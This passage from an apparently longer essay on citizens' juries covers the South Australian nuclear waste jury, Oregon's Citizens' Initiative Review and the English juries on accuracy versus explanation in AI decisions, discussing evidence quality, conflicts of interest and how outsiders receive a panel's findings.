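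### Who wrote the study and who chose the witnesses

On 3 November 2016, three days before the second jury reported, ABC radio drew attention to who had written the study. According to SBS, two of its six writers, Charles McCombie and Neil Chapman, were president and vice-president of the Association for Regional and International Underground Storage (ARIUS). ARIUS promotes shared repositories of the kind the study assessed.

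The same day, Mark Parnell, a Greens member of the state's upper house, asked whether the premier would have the jury postpone its recommendations until its members were fully informed about the conflict of interest. The minister who replied promised only to pass the question on (Parliament of South Australia, *Legislative Council*, 2016), and the jury finished on schedule.

The connection does not prove the figures were wrong. Experts on multinational repositories have often spent years arguing for them, and a commission that excluded all such experts might have struggled to find competent authors. The larger problem was that this was the only business case. If people with no stake in the idea had made a second estimate, jurors could have compared the two.

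Some jurors were suspicious well before the radio report. newDemocracy had advised the government to ask the public open questions and avoid "selling" an outcome, but Carson says much of the official publicity did the opposite. The second jury therefore arrived with little trust, and jurors confronted facilitators with examples of the publicity as "proof" that the government had already decided. Carson concedes that the publicity made this charge plausible.

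Jurors also wanted stronger evidence. In Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2016), a member quotes an opponent of the project who recalled that jurors insisted the government make the business case watertight or abandon the plan. Tim Johnson, who managed the project for Jacobs, told the parliamentary committee that firming up the business case would take six years and $300–600 million before the state could decide whether to go ahead.

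InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) describes a separate dispute over the choice of witnesses. DemocracyCo took advice on possible witnesses from a reference group that included Business SA, a business lobby, and the Conservation Council, an environmental group. Each juror then received five red stickers to vote for the people they wanted to hear. After the vote, DemocracyCo added three witnesses, including Johnson.

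Emma Lawson, who ran DemocracyCo, said that before voting, the jurors had listed what they wanted to learn. They had asked about the financial model but hadn't chosen anyone to explain it. She also saw gaps on regulation and on radiation and health. One juror, Brett Aylen, told InDaily that he felt "a little bit manipulated" and that the change would have been more acceptable if the organisers had said beforehand that it might happen. Another was comfortable with the additions but thought the process might lean slightly towards storage. Nigel McBride, the head of Business SA, complained that anti-nuclear views had too much prominence.

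Lawson had a good reason, because a jury that doubts a model should question someone who worked on it, and these jurors would otherwise have lost the chance. But because the rule became known only after the vote, Johnson looked like the organisers' witness, called to correct the jury's choice. If the organisers had publicly announced in advance that the people who produced any major piece of evidence must appear, Johnson would still have testified but would have aroused much less suspicion.

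### The verdict and its reasons

The jury gave Premier Jay Weatherill a 50-page report on 6 November 2016. The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) reports that two-thirds of the members did not want the state to store high-level waste "under any circumstances", while SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* puts the share at 70%. Carson counts 328 jurors, so two-thirds would be about 219 people.

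The majority gave all three kinds of reasons described in the opening section. They doubted the project's economics and safety, which are questions of fact. They also lacked confidence in the government to deliver, run and regulate the facility, which is a question of trust. Finally, they stressed the strong objections of Aboriginal communities and the lack of consent, which is a question of who may impose a risk on whom. This objection had a history in South Australia, where Britain tested nuclear weapons on Aboriginal land in the 1950s and 1960s.

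These reasons do not all support a refusal "under any circumstances". Doubts about a business case justify waiting for a better one, and distrust of a government justifies waiting for stronger institutions or independent control. The lack of consent is a better basis for an unconditional refusal because more research on prices or rock formations would not produce consent, though the communities might change their minds. Readers can't tell from a single vote how many jurors each reason persuaded.

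The jury had perhaps four Indigenous members, so it also could not give or withhold consent on behalf of Aboriginal people. It could only recognise that the communities had objected and decide that their objection should count. That was a reasonable judgement for a representative group of citizens, but the government would have had to ask the communities directly to find out what they would accept.

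### The end of the proposal

The verdict did not bind the government. Weatherill first said that the debate was not over and that he had to consider the whole community's views. On 14 November he announced a referendum. The same month the Liberal opposition leader, Steven Marshall, declared the idea dead. McBride of Business SA agreed, and held the Liberals and the jury jointly responsible. In 2017 Weatherill also accepted that the idea was dead and ruled out pursuing the plan in government, and the referendum never took place.

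As with the Danish decisions on gene technology and irradiation, the jury was only one cause of the outcome. Whatever it had recommended, a referendum would have been hard to win without the opposition's support. But the government had presented the jury as the centre of its search for consent, so it could hardly claim afterwards to have found it.

Some politicians still liked the project. Dennis Hood, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the commission's findings, presented the committee's final report in October 2017 and called the proposal the "most unique opportunity" for growth and stability that he knew of for the state (Parliament of South Australia, *Legislative Council*, 2017).

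### Whether the jury judged the evidence

On a favourable reading, the jury recognised that the evidence was weak and its authors had conflicts of interest, and refused to rely on it. The best support for this comes from the American reviewers. According to a speaker in Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2017), Liberal members of the committee pushed for an independent review, and the whole committee, including its Labor members, agreed. He said they wanted reviewers who had worked as little as possible in the state's nuclear industry. The review, dated 11 November, concluded that it would be premature to decide on the project's commercial viability from the Jacobs study alone.

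However, the reviewers disagreed with the jury on some points. They considered the study "an acceptable starting point" for more detailed work and thought the project might prove attractive. Their findings support the jurors who would not accept the $51 billion figure, but they don't show that the repository would have lost money or that the state was right to stop investigating.

An unfavourable reading is that distrust and group pressure replaced technical assessment, and the organisers' own account gives this considerable support. In the later sessions, some jurors put red dots on their name tags to signal that they would vote no, which Carson compares to wearing a "GUILTY" pin on a criminal jury. newDemocracy received about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. On the fifth day, sessions ran late and took up time that jurors needed for drafting. Craig Wilkins of the Conservation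 Council, whose side won, had complained before the verdict that the organisers were using a method meant for fewer than 50 people on a group seven times larger.

These were serious faults, but they probably don't explain the result. If about 219 jurors voted no and 109 did not, there would still have been a majority for no even if each of the 30 comments represented a changed vote. The fourth day also went well. Jurors discussed what they had learned in groups of seven, did so again at new tables, then wrote up the best arguments on each side. A small faction could hardly have controlled all those conversations, though it may have made some people less willing to speak.

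The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. The jurors had to be given a witness on the model that mattered most, they heard too little at the start about the repository's design, and they learned of the authors' connection to ARIUS just before the last weekend, if at all. Carson says the report contained insights that experts and politicians had missed, but she gives no example, and her foundation had a reputation to protect. She is more credible when she admits faults. In hindsight, she would have preferred seven local juries of 40 to 50 people, each hearing its own witnesses, followed by a joint meeting.

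### Judging independence without redoing the analysis

The jurors could not have rebuilt a financial model covering many decades, but they could see that it deserved caution by asking who had written it, what else those people did, whether anyone else had produced an estimate and whether any country had agreed to the price. A lay person can understand the answers, which in this case supported the same conclusion as the reviewers' technical work.

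Judgements about independence can still be wrong. A rumour spread that Luca Belgiorno-Nettis, the founder of newDemocracy, had energy interests that gave him a reason to manufacture consent for the repository. According to Carson, his family's company had invested in solar power but sold out in 2014. If it had kept the investment, he would have had a reason to prefer a no vote. newDemocracy decided not to correct the rumour and was later unsure whether this had been right. Jurors need reliable information about the interests of experts and organisers, as they do about prices.

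A conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check the work, but it doesn't show whether there is an error or how large it is. Here the government did things in the wrong order, because the independent review reached parliament five days after the jury had disbanded. With the review, jurors could have discussed how much too high a price of $1.75 million was, separately from their doubts about the government. A jury assessing an AI developer's own safety case would face the same difficulty, so its convener would need to commission the outside review early enough for jurors to question the reviewers as well as the developer.

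## Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review and whether outsiders accept a panel's findings

In Oregon, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to a statewide vote. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen randomly selected voters study one of these measures and write a page about it for other voters. The state prints the page in the official voters' pamphlet, which reaches voters at about the same time as their ballots. Unlike the Danish, French and South Australian panels, which reported to governments that could ignore them, an Oregon panel reports to the people who make the decision. Researchers can therefore measure how its findings affect voters who weren't on the panel.

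John Gastil, a communication scholar, was among the first to propose such a process, in a book published in 2000. Two Oregon activists took up the idea and lobbied the state legislature, and a nonprofit organisation, Healthy Democracy Oregon, ran a pilot in 2008. The legislature authorised a trial in 2009. In 2011 it created a permanent commission of former panellists, moderators and citizens appointed by the governor, according to the legislature's briefing *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission?*

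Gastil has also led much of the research on the Review, with Katherine Knobloch and others. The National Science Foundation, a public funder, paid for most of it. By 2014 the Democracy Fund, a foundation, was supporting both the panels and the research. The researchers criticise the Review freely, but Gastil helped to invent the method and so has an interest in its success. The South Australian jurors would have been right to ask about that interest.

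### How a panel tests its claims and writes its page

*Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2010) describes the first two official panels. Healthy Democracy wrote to 10,000 randomly chosen voters, and 3.5% replied. From those who replied, staff chose 24 members and five alternates for each panel, matching the state's voters in age, sex, ethnicity, education, party and place of residence. Members received $150 a day plus expenses, and some received help with childcare.

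Each panel met for five days. Members first practised picking out factual claims and turning them into questions. Advocates for and against the measure then presented their cases, with equal time and a chance to rebut each other. Organisers and advocates had drawn up a list of possible witnesses, and members voted electronically for the ones who could tell them what they still needed to know. Some witnesses had no side in the campaign and could confirm an advocate's claim, debunk it, or explain that nobody could predict a particular effect precisely.

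The panel then voted repeatedly on which claims mattered most, and small committees met after hours to redraft them. A claim became a "key finding" only if at least 14 of the 24 members considered it both relevant and accurate. On the last day, supporters and opponents of the measure wrote separate statements of their arguments. Each group checked the other's statement, and staff and the research team checked both. The writers accepted every correction, including one that removed a large numerical error. This was good for voters, but it meant that the research team later graded the accuracy of statements it had helped to correct.

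Organisers changed the procedure in 2014, partly to save money. They cut the panels to about 20 members and four days, and largely dropped the neutral witnesses. Members now started with a list of claims that the advocates had written. They paired conflicting claims, wrote questions about the conflicts, and put these questions to both sides at the same table. They then sorted the claims by strength and reliability, and narrowed them to about ten.

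Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, think that the face-to-face questioning helped members weigh the competing claims. They are more critical of the other changes. Starting from the advocates' wording saved time but gave the campaigns more power over the final text. Members often had to vote on which claims to keep before they could edit them, so they might lose important information because an advocate had worded a claim unfairly or got a statistic wrong. Without neutral witnesses, some members also had trouble deciding between advocates who contradicted each other. The paper recommends bringing these witnesses back wherever money and politics allow.

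### Measure 73, from hearing to ballot

The first official panel, in August 2010, examined Measure 73, which proposed raising the minimum sentence for certain repeat sex offenders to 25 years and requiring at least 90 days in custody for a third offence of driving under the influence of drink or drugs. A retired district attorney led the case for it, and two lobbyists for criminal defence lawyers led the case against. More than half of the members recalled arriving undecided. By the end, 21 opposed the measure and three supported it.

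The supporters may have lost some votes through their own behaviour. Their lead advocate told members more than once that sentencing was too complex for people without extensive training. The closing presentation included a long slide show of car-crash victims, and one member complained that this had wasted time the advocates could have spent on facts. As at the Danish hearing on environmental economics, it is hard to tell how much members were judging the evidence and how much they were judging the person presenting it.

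The transcript shows how panel members dropped one claim. Supporters of the measure had told the panel that each dollar spent on imprisonment saved the state four dollars. The three members who favoured the measure considered using this figure in their statement, but left it out because they had no proof of it and remembered another chart that put the saving at only $1.03. Their restraint is more impressive because they had an obvious motive to use the number.

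Another omission was less satisfactory. Most members wanted to warn voters that the measure combined two unrelated subjects, sex crimes and impaired driving. They planned to do this in a section for points on which the whole panel agreed, but organisers told them that the law allowed only neutral statements there, and the warning was left out of the pamphlet.

In the statement reprinted in *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (Citizens' Initiative Review, 2021), 21 members endorsed the key finding, one of five, that mandatory minimum sentences had "not proven a significant deterrent" to these crimes. The opponents' section went beyond this lack of proof and claimed that longer sentences had "little or no effect as a deterrent". The supporters' section cited statistics as evidence that mandatory sentences reduce violent crime. That can also be true, since people in prison can't commit crimes outside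 it, whether or not the threat of prison deters anyone. The page did not explain any of this, though a careful reader could work it out.

The two sides also described the cost differently. Opponents wrote that the measure would require $238 million over ten years, and supporters wrote that it would cost a fifth of 1% of the state's general fund. This difference in framing was probably more persuasive than anything either side could have added about prison budgets.

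Gastil and Knobloch tested the panel's page in an online experiment with 431 Oregon voters who had not yet voted or opened the pamphlet. They randomly assigned people to see nothing, a letter introducing the pamphlet, the official summary and cost estimate, or the panel's page. Among people who then said they would vote yes or no, 66% to 69% in each of the first three groups chose yes, compared with about 40% in the group that saw the panel's page.

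The headline figures exclude undecided people, and reading the panel's page made more people undecided. Only 45% of those who read it were ready to say yes or no, compared with 56% in the two groups that saw nothing or just the letter. Counting the undecided, support fell from about 38% to 18%, while opposition rose from about 18% to 27%. The page therefore increased indecision slightly more than opposition, a reasonable response from readers who learned that a popular proposal has unclear benefits.

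The measure passed anyway, with 57% of the vote. Gastil and Knobloch estimate that 60% of voters did not know about the panel's page and that only 20% read it thoroughly, figures they present as plausible approximations. The later peer-reviewed analysis, *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018), reports that the experiment also changed voters' knowledge and how they traded off competing values. A telephone survey in the same study linked reading the page to voting choices, but some of its other findings were mixed.

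### How accurate the pages were

Gastil, Knobloch and Richards checked every assertion in the nine statements that panels wrote between 2010 and 2014. Six dealt with statewide measures in Oregon, and three came from pilots in Colorado, Phoenix and Oregon's Jackson County. The researchers asked whether each assertion was verifiable, whether the evidence before the panel supported it, and whether it agreed with the text of the measure and other public facts. On average, 98% of sentences passed. Five statements had no problems, and the worst, on labelling genetically modified food, scored 91.3%.

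The panels' errors were small. A panel on casinos wrote that 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue would go to the state lottery, but the measure gave the lottery only 80% of that, or 20 cents. The panel on food labels implied that producers would have to label foods as "non-GM", which the measure did not require. A county panel wrote that a ban on modified crops would let people file "frivolous" lawsuits, which in law means lawsuits with no legal basis. The measure did not authorise such lawsuits.

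Gastil and colleagues also found two policy recommendations among the key findings, where readers would expect facts. The food-label panel, for example, listed as a finding that "we should label" modified salmon if shops were going to sell it. That is a judgement about what the state should do, not a fact, even with 14 or 15 votes behind it.

A high score for accuracy doesn't rule out important omissions. The county panel had discussed a legal ground for challenging the crop ban but left it off its page, and someone later sued on that ground. The scorers also checked claims partly against the evidence the panel had heard, so the panel could have received a perfect score even if every witness had missed the same problem, as happened with the two types of marker gene in France.

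In 2014, panels in Oregon and Colorado examined similar proposals to require labels on genetically modified food and heard from some of the same advocates, so comparing them is a useful test of consistency. The Oregon panel opposed labels by 11 to 9 and the Colorado panel supported them by the same margin, but their findings overlapped considerably. Both told voters that 64 countries already required labels, that the new labels would not identify the modified ingredients, that meat from animals raised on modified feed would be exempt, and that shoppers could already look for organic or non-GMO labels.

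This suggests that two panels can largely agree about the facts and still disagree about what to do, which is a good reason to report findings separately from votes. But the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both panels started from lists of claims that the advocates supplied.

The panels also gave different impressions of the science on health. The county panel reported that most mainstream science supported the safety of available modified crops, while the Colorado panel reported that nobody had carried out long-term epidemiological studies of the crops' effects on people. Both statements may be true, but a voter who read only the Colorado panel's would have been much more worried than one who read only the county panel's.

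Technical subjects were also harder for the members. Only half of the Oregon food-label panel said they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision, compared with 84% of the panel on primary elections that met the same week. Poor organisation contributed to this. At times neither the members nor the moderators knew whether a vote was to choose findings to edit or findings to include in the final text.

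### What readers learned

The research team's most consistent result is that people who read a panel's page know more about the measure. In 2014 the researchers gave voters true-or-false questions about five measures. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Measure | Did not read the page | Read the page |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, primary elections | 36% | 44% |
| Oregon, food labels | 39% | 56% |
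| Jackson County, modified crops | 50% | 65% |
| Colorado, food labels | 36% | 50% |
| Phoenix, pensions | 34% | 44% |

Across all five, with a combined sample of 1,600, reading the page was associated with a gain of about 13 percentage points after the researchers controlled for age, education, sex, party and interest in politics. The gap between voters with the least and the most formal education was about 9 points.

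These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers counted people as readers only if they spent a minimum time on the page, which was 30 seconds in Colorado. This appears to explain why the Oregon surveys showed a panel's page to 630 people but compared only 309 readers with the control group, and why the Colorado figures include only 104 of 278 people. People who take the time to read a page may also answer questions more carefully, and the researchers dropped nobody from the control groups, so the comparison is no longer fully random. In Phoenix, voters chose for themselves whether to read.

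The same problem affects the results on voting. Reading the panel's page reduced support for food labels among Colorado voters who spent at least 30 seconds on it. When the researchers included everyone, the page made almost no difference, with support at 41.4% among people who saw only the state's official guide and 40.8% among those who also saw the panel's page.

In an earlier survey experiment on a 2012 tax measure, voters learned more from the panel's page than from similar amounts of paid campaign arguments or the official explanations, according to the Democracy Fund. After reading the page on food labels in Oregon, both supporters and opponents became more willing to accept true statements, including ones that were awkward for their side. They tended to become unsure about false statements without rejecting them.

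A panel's page can only help voters who see it. In the research team's telephone surveys, 42% of likely voters had heard of the Review by the end of the 2010 campaign, and 54% by the end of the 2014 campaign. In 2014, 36% read a panel's page before voting. The true figures may be lower, because people who agree to answer questions about an election are probably more interested in politics than people who hang up. The slides *The Citizens’ Initiative Review* give response rates of 9% for the 2010 survey and 4% for the 2012 survey.

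### Whether readers accept the panel's judgement

Readers can learn from a panel without accepting its verdict. Most readers in 2010 seem to have paid little attention to how the panel's members voted. Even in the last week of the campaign, more than half did not claim to know the panel's position. Most of those who tried to recall it were wrong, and most said it made no difference to them.

Readers sometimes moved against the panel's majority. In 2010 a second panel supported a system of medical marijuana dispensaries by 13 to 11. Voters who had read its page were much less likely to support the measure than other pamphlet readers, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups. The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 113, and readers chose whether to read the page. The page's first key finding, which 23 of the 24 members endorsed, was that the measure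 lacked clarity on regulation and enforcement. A plausible explanation is that many readers, unlike the panel's majority, decided that the benefits didn't outweigh this defect.

Colorado's careful readers likewise turned against food labels, although the panel had supported them by 11 votes to 9. These readers apparently used the panel's findings to reach their own conclusions. However, such a close vote gave them little reason to follow the majority, so they might have deferred more to a nearly unanimous panel.

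People seem to find a panel more useful when it agrees with them. Among people who had opposed the sentencing measure before the campaign, 46% called the panel's key findings very important to their decision, compared with 21% of its early supporters. The pattern reversed on medical marijuana, where the panel leaned in favour. There, 41% of early supporters and 11% of early opponents called the findings very important. This tendency is a problem for anyone who hopes that a panel will reconcile the losing side to a decision.

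What outsiders know about how a panel works also matters. In usability tests, voters indicated that they would need to know more about the Review before trusting its statements more. The researchers also asked 265 Oregon voters who knew the Review well to rank four of its features. The most common first choice was that no member should dominate the discussion (35%), followed by sensible, well-supported arguments from witnesses (31%). In Colorado and Phoenix, clear majorities wanted neutral experts as well as advocates, and the page to show how the panel had voted.

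Respondents were evenly divided between preferring a small panel that deliberates more thoroughly and a larger one that represents the population better. The argument that outsiders should trust a panel because its members resemble them may therefore be less convincing for a panel of only 20, because some people will reasonably doubt that it includes anyone like them.

*Emanating Effects* (Knobloch, Barthel and Gastil, 2019) argues that voters who hear about a panel and use its work may also come to feel more capable of taking part in politics. That would be a benefit, but these voters might still think the panel had misread the evidence.

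The Oregon results also can't show how people react when a government rejects a panel's advice, because Oregon voters make the final decision themselves. In France and South Australia, people suspected that the government had made up its mind before the panel met. A panel that advises a regulator or an AI company would be much more likely to face that suspicion than Oregon's panels are.

### Trusted sources or blind deference

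Few voters have time to study every measure on a ballot, so most rely on shortcuts such as party endorsements. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, proposes that they use the work of citizens' panels instead. A voter who knows little about a measure would then at least follow the judgement of similar people who had learned a lot about it. Gastil and the political theorist Mark Warren argue more broadly that panels can serve as trusted sources for busy citizens. Panels have some advantages over parties and campaigns. Their members have no election to win, selection by lot makes it difficult for an interest group to fill a panel with its supporters, and the panel disbands afterwards.

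The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that people outside a panel would have to defer to it blindly. Panel members change their minds because of what they hear and discuss, and a voter who has heard none of it can't know whether it would have changed hers. If she follows the panel, she accepts its conclusion because of who reached it, when in a democracy she should be given reasons she can assess for herself.

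Divided panels make this objection stronger. Suppose an Oregon voter trusts the food-label panel because its members were people like her. She cannot know whether she would have joined the 11 who opposed labels or the 9 who supported them. If she had lived in Colorado, where most of the panel supported labels, the same reasoning would have led her to vote the other way.

One reply is that voters can sensibly defer to a panel whose work they can't check, as we all do with doctors and engineers, if they have evidence that it is competent and honest. They could look at how organisers chose the panel, whether both sides had a fair hearing, and how accurate earlier panels had been. This is a good answer in principle, but voters in the usability tests felt they knew too little about the Review, and very few people will ever read an evaluation of it.

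Another reply is that Oregon's panels give voters reasons as well as a verdict. The evidence on medical marijuana and food labels supports this, because many readers drew on the panel's findings but reached the opposite conclusion. Voters also have other sources. In one 2010 survey, almost two-thirds of pamphlet readers gave at least moderate importance to both the panel's arguments and the paid arguments from campaigners.

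But readers may not weigh reasons very carefully. In Jackson County, the researchers presented the same arguments in different orders. When the arguments in favour came first, 63% of readers rated the opposing arguments as weak or very weak. When the opposing arguments came first, 61% rated them as strong or very strong. Readers who disagree with a panel may therefore not have thought the matter through.

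I think that these replies mostly succeed for questions of acceptable risk and only partly succeed for questions of fact.

A voter can decide for herself whether longer sentences are worth $238 million, but she can't check from a one-page statement whether they deter crime. For that she has to trust 21 panel members, who in turn trusted their witnesses. Publishing the panel's reasons gives her more to think about, but she still has to trust the panel.

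### Panels and organised groups

A broader criticism is that selection by lot neglects the wider public. On this view, supporters of citizens' panels imagine politics as a reasoned conversation among individuals who have put their interests aside, whereas most people form their political opinions as members of families, churches, unions, parties and movements. These groups compete for power over many years, and because they expect to meet again, they have reasons to compromise and accept defeat. A panel that disbands after a week can't make a bargain on anyone's behalf or hold anyone to it.

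An alternative to a panel is for the affected groups to work out a decision among themselves, as they did with the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate over a new algorithm, but patients and donor families demanded a say. The groups argued for about ten years over what was fair. Nobody got everything they wanted, but most of those involved could accept the result. A panel could have produced a recommendation much faster, but the groups that had to live with it might not have felt committed to it.

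Oregon's experience supports part of this criticism, because the panels depended on organised groups. Random selection can make a panel balanced, but its members would still hear a one-sided case without competent advocates on each side. In 2010 organisers passed over one measure partly because it had no organised opposition. The main opponents of medical marijuana dispensaries, a sheriff and a district attorney, worked more than two hours away and could not attend for the whole week.

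The criticism is less persuasive as a case against all panels. Long negotiations favour people with the money and patience to keep attending, and they work badly when a decision is urgent. Oregon's panel could be useful without replacing organised politics, because campaigns argued their cases, the panel examined them, and the whole electorate decided.

### What has become of the Review

A lack of money has limited the Review from the start. In 2010 Healthy Democracy could afford to examine only two measures. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017), an association of academics, noted that each Oregon panel still relied on private funding, even though the legislature had made the Review permanent. In the 2014 survey of Oregonians, 70% preferred to keep private funding and one or two reviews per election, and 30% wanted the state to pay for a review of every statewide measure.

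Private funding protects the Review from politicians who might want to influence it, but it also affects the quality of the evidence. Neutral witnesses are expensive to recruit and require a longer meeting. When organisers cut costs in 2014, they dropped these witnesses, who were best placed to tell members which advocate was right.

By 2022, no jurisdiction outside Oregon had written the Review into law, although organisers had run pilots or made proposals in several American states and Switzerland (Gastil, *Can Voters Trust Each Other*, 2022). After a 2016 pilot in Massachusetts, a bill there would have funded reviews from the state budget.

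The published collection of Oregon panels' statements covers 2010 to 2018. The state's manual for the voters' pamphlet, revised in January 2024, still included a section on the Review's commission (Oregon Secretary of State, 2024). The state had therefore kept a place for a panel's findings, but a panel can use it only if someone funds its meeting.

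## British citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation in AI

In February 2019 two citizens' juries in England considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions "even if that results in less accurate decisions". Unlike Oregon's panels, which had listened to campaigners who contradicted each other about the facts, the English jurors heard advocates who disagreed about whether accuracy or explanation mattered more. But the question implied that they couldn't have both, and some computer scientists think this is often false.

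The British government had asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. Their *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes how the ICO commissioned the juries together with a health research centre at the University of Manchester. The Turing Institute did not commission the juries.

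### Jurors, witnesses and scenarios

A jury of 18 people met in Coventry for five days, and a second jury of 18 other people met in Manchester the following week. The British social enterprise Citizens' Juries c.i.c. ran both with the Jefferson Center, the American organisation whose founder devised the citizens' jury in 1971.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied, mostly through a job website. The organisers chose 36 who roughly matched the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity and education, and whose comfort with automated decisions matched the results of a national survey. They interviewed applicants by telephone to exclude anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject or a conflict of interest, and paid each juror £500 plus £25 in expenses. The Jefferson Center calls this "random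 selection" on its website, but everyone in the pool had answered an advertisement or heard about the juries from someone else. Graduates made up 33% of the jurors, compared with 27% of the population.

Four witnesses spoke on the first two days. Sofia Olhede, a statistician, explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Rhiannon Webster, a lawyer, covered data protection. Andre Freitas, a computer scientist, then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, argued for explanation. Three people with no stake in the outcome had reviewed the materials for scientific rigour and for bias towards either side.

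On the third and fourth days, jurors discussed four possible uses of AI. A hospital would use it to diagnose strokes from symptoms, medical history and brain scans, because specialists are not always available. The health service would use it to predict which patients were likely to reject a transplanted kidney, and would give priority to those at low risk. A private company would use it to shortlist job applicants by predicting who would perform well. A police force would use it to decide which people accused of minor offences could enter a rehabilitation programme and avoid court.

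The jurors chose between the same three imaginary systems each time. System A followed "if-then" rules written by experts. It could explain its decisions fully but was right only 75% of the time, less often than a human expert. System B was a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. It was right 85% of the time, as often as a human expert, and could show which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C was a deep neural network, which was right 95% of the time but gave no explanation. A fifth witness, the computer scientist Allan Tucker, described how the systems would work in each setting.

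### The votes

The table gives the combined votes of the two juries.

| Use of AI | System A (75%, full explanation) | System B (85%, partial explanation) | System C (95%, no explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

On kidney matching, 13 jurors said it was at least fairly important for patients to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that offered one. At least ten jurors therefore chose to do without explanations even though they valued them.

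The other results are harder to interpret. In recruitment, most jurors chose the middle option, but they may have weighed accuracy against explanation or just liked the idea of a compromise. The two juries also differed, although they had heard the same witnesses. Manchester's jurors split six for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B. On criminal justice, System A got the most votes but not a majority. The votes suggest that most jurors wanted at least a partial explanation outside medicine, but they don't show agreement on how much accuracy to give up for it.

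The votes also do not show how opinions changed over the five days, because jurors voted only once on each scenario. The best account of any change is HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page by the Manchester researchers. At first, jurors worried that AI would put people out of work, that hackers would attack it and that "the robots might take over". They then realised that companies already used it for lending and dating apps, and came to see benefits such as fewer human errors. The introductory material included a BBC documentary called *The Joy of AI*, so the organisers' choice of material may partly explain the jurors' growing confidence.

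### Why jurors treated medicine differently

In medicine, jurors cared most about the result, because a faster and more accurate stroke diagnosis would save lives and better matching would waste fewer kidneys. One juror compared being offered a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner only needs to know that she has won. Jurors also thought patients could do little with an explanation because they couldn't change the medical facts behind the decision. Some noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached a diagnosis.

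A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to challenge the decision or to do better next time. Jurors saw less value in accuracy in hiring because they doubted there was always one best person for a job. In the criminal justice scenario, they wanted explanations to reveal bias and to help officers talk to offenders about what they had done. Some, however, thought a consistent machine might correct the prejudices of individual officers.

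These are good reasons that fit the details of each case. The jurors also held people and machines to a fairly consistent standard. Only one thought an AI decision needed an explanation where a human decision would not normally come with one, and nobody wanted explanations in every context.

The choice of witnesses may have widened the contrast, though. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients in the medical scenarios, but relied on recruiters and criminal justice professionals in the other two. No rejected applicant or accused person described what it was like to receive an unexplained decision. Such a witness might have moved the vote on recruitment further towards explanation.

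### What the regulator did with the findings

In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute presented the juries' findings at three discussions with data scientists, executives, lawyers and others who worked with AI. In May, jurors met policymakers at a workshop. The interim report, published in June, made context one of the guiding principles of the planned guidance. Organisations would have to consider how urgent a decision was, whether the person affected could change the factors behind it, and how much room there was for bias, all of which had come up in the juries or the discussions with industry.

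The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute reasoned that people who don't want a technical explanation may still want another kind, such as information about how the system was tested for safety. The regulator therefore did not turn the votes into a rule that hospitals need not explain AI decisions. This was sensible because the jurors' reasons were more useful than their choice between three imaginary systems, and the law already gave people some rights to information about automated decisions.

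By 2021 the ICO and the Turing Institute had issued the guidance, which van der Veer and colleagues say the juries informed. It advised organisations to be transparent and accountable, consider context and reflect on how a system affects individuals and society. The juries therefore had a clear way to influence policy, but advice this general might have been much the same without them.

### Whether accuracy and explanation really conflict

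The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the supposed conflict between accuracy and explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A "black box" is a model whose reasoning people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin mainly argued that when data fit in a table of meaningful categories, such as age or number of previous convictions, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones once the developer has prepared the data properly.

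She argues on theoretical grounds that many different models can usually fit the same data almost equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple enough for a person to understand. In her best-known example, a short list of rules using only age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used by American courts.

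Rudin also argued that openness can improve accuracy, because developers who can follow a model's reasoning can find and correct mistakes in the data. She was sceptical of the common alternative of keeping the complex model and adding a separate explanation afterwards. Such an explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the model does, because one that was always right could replace the model.

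The organisers offered jurors nothing like Rudin's short list of rules, which a computer had learned from data but anyone could read. Experts had written System A's rules by hand, and the two systems that learned from data were both harder to understand. If jurors could have chosen a fully explained system with 85% or 90% accuracy, many of the difficult choices about recruitment and criminal justice might have disappeared.

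The reply is that some problems need complex models. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explanation and that simple models sometimes do just as well, but they maintain that complex systems can generally capture complicated patterns more accurately. This is most plausible for images, such as the brain scans in the stroke scenario. Rudin thought even image classifiers could be made more understandable, for example by having them compare parts of a picture with known examples, but she accepted that models that are both accurate and understandable can take more work to build.

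Even for medical images, the organisers made System C more accurate than the research suggested. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 25 studies in which deep learning performed as well as health professionals, whereas System C was supposed to perform considerably better than human experts. They explain that they chose the accuracy figures to give jurors clear choices, not to describe real systems. That is acceptable in a thought experiment, but a hospital can't use the votes to decide whether to buy a particular product.

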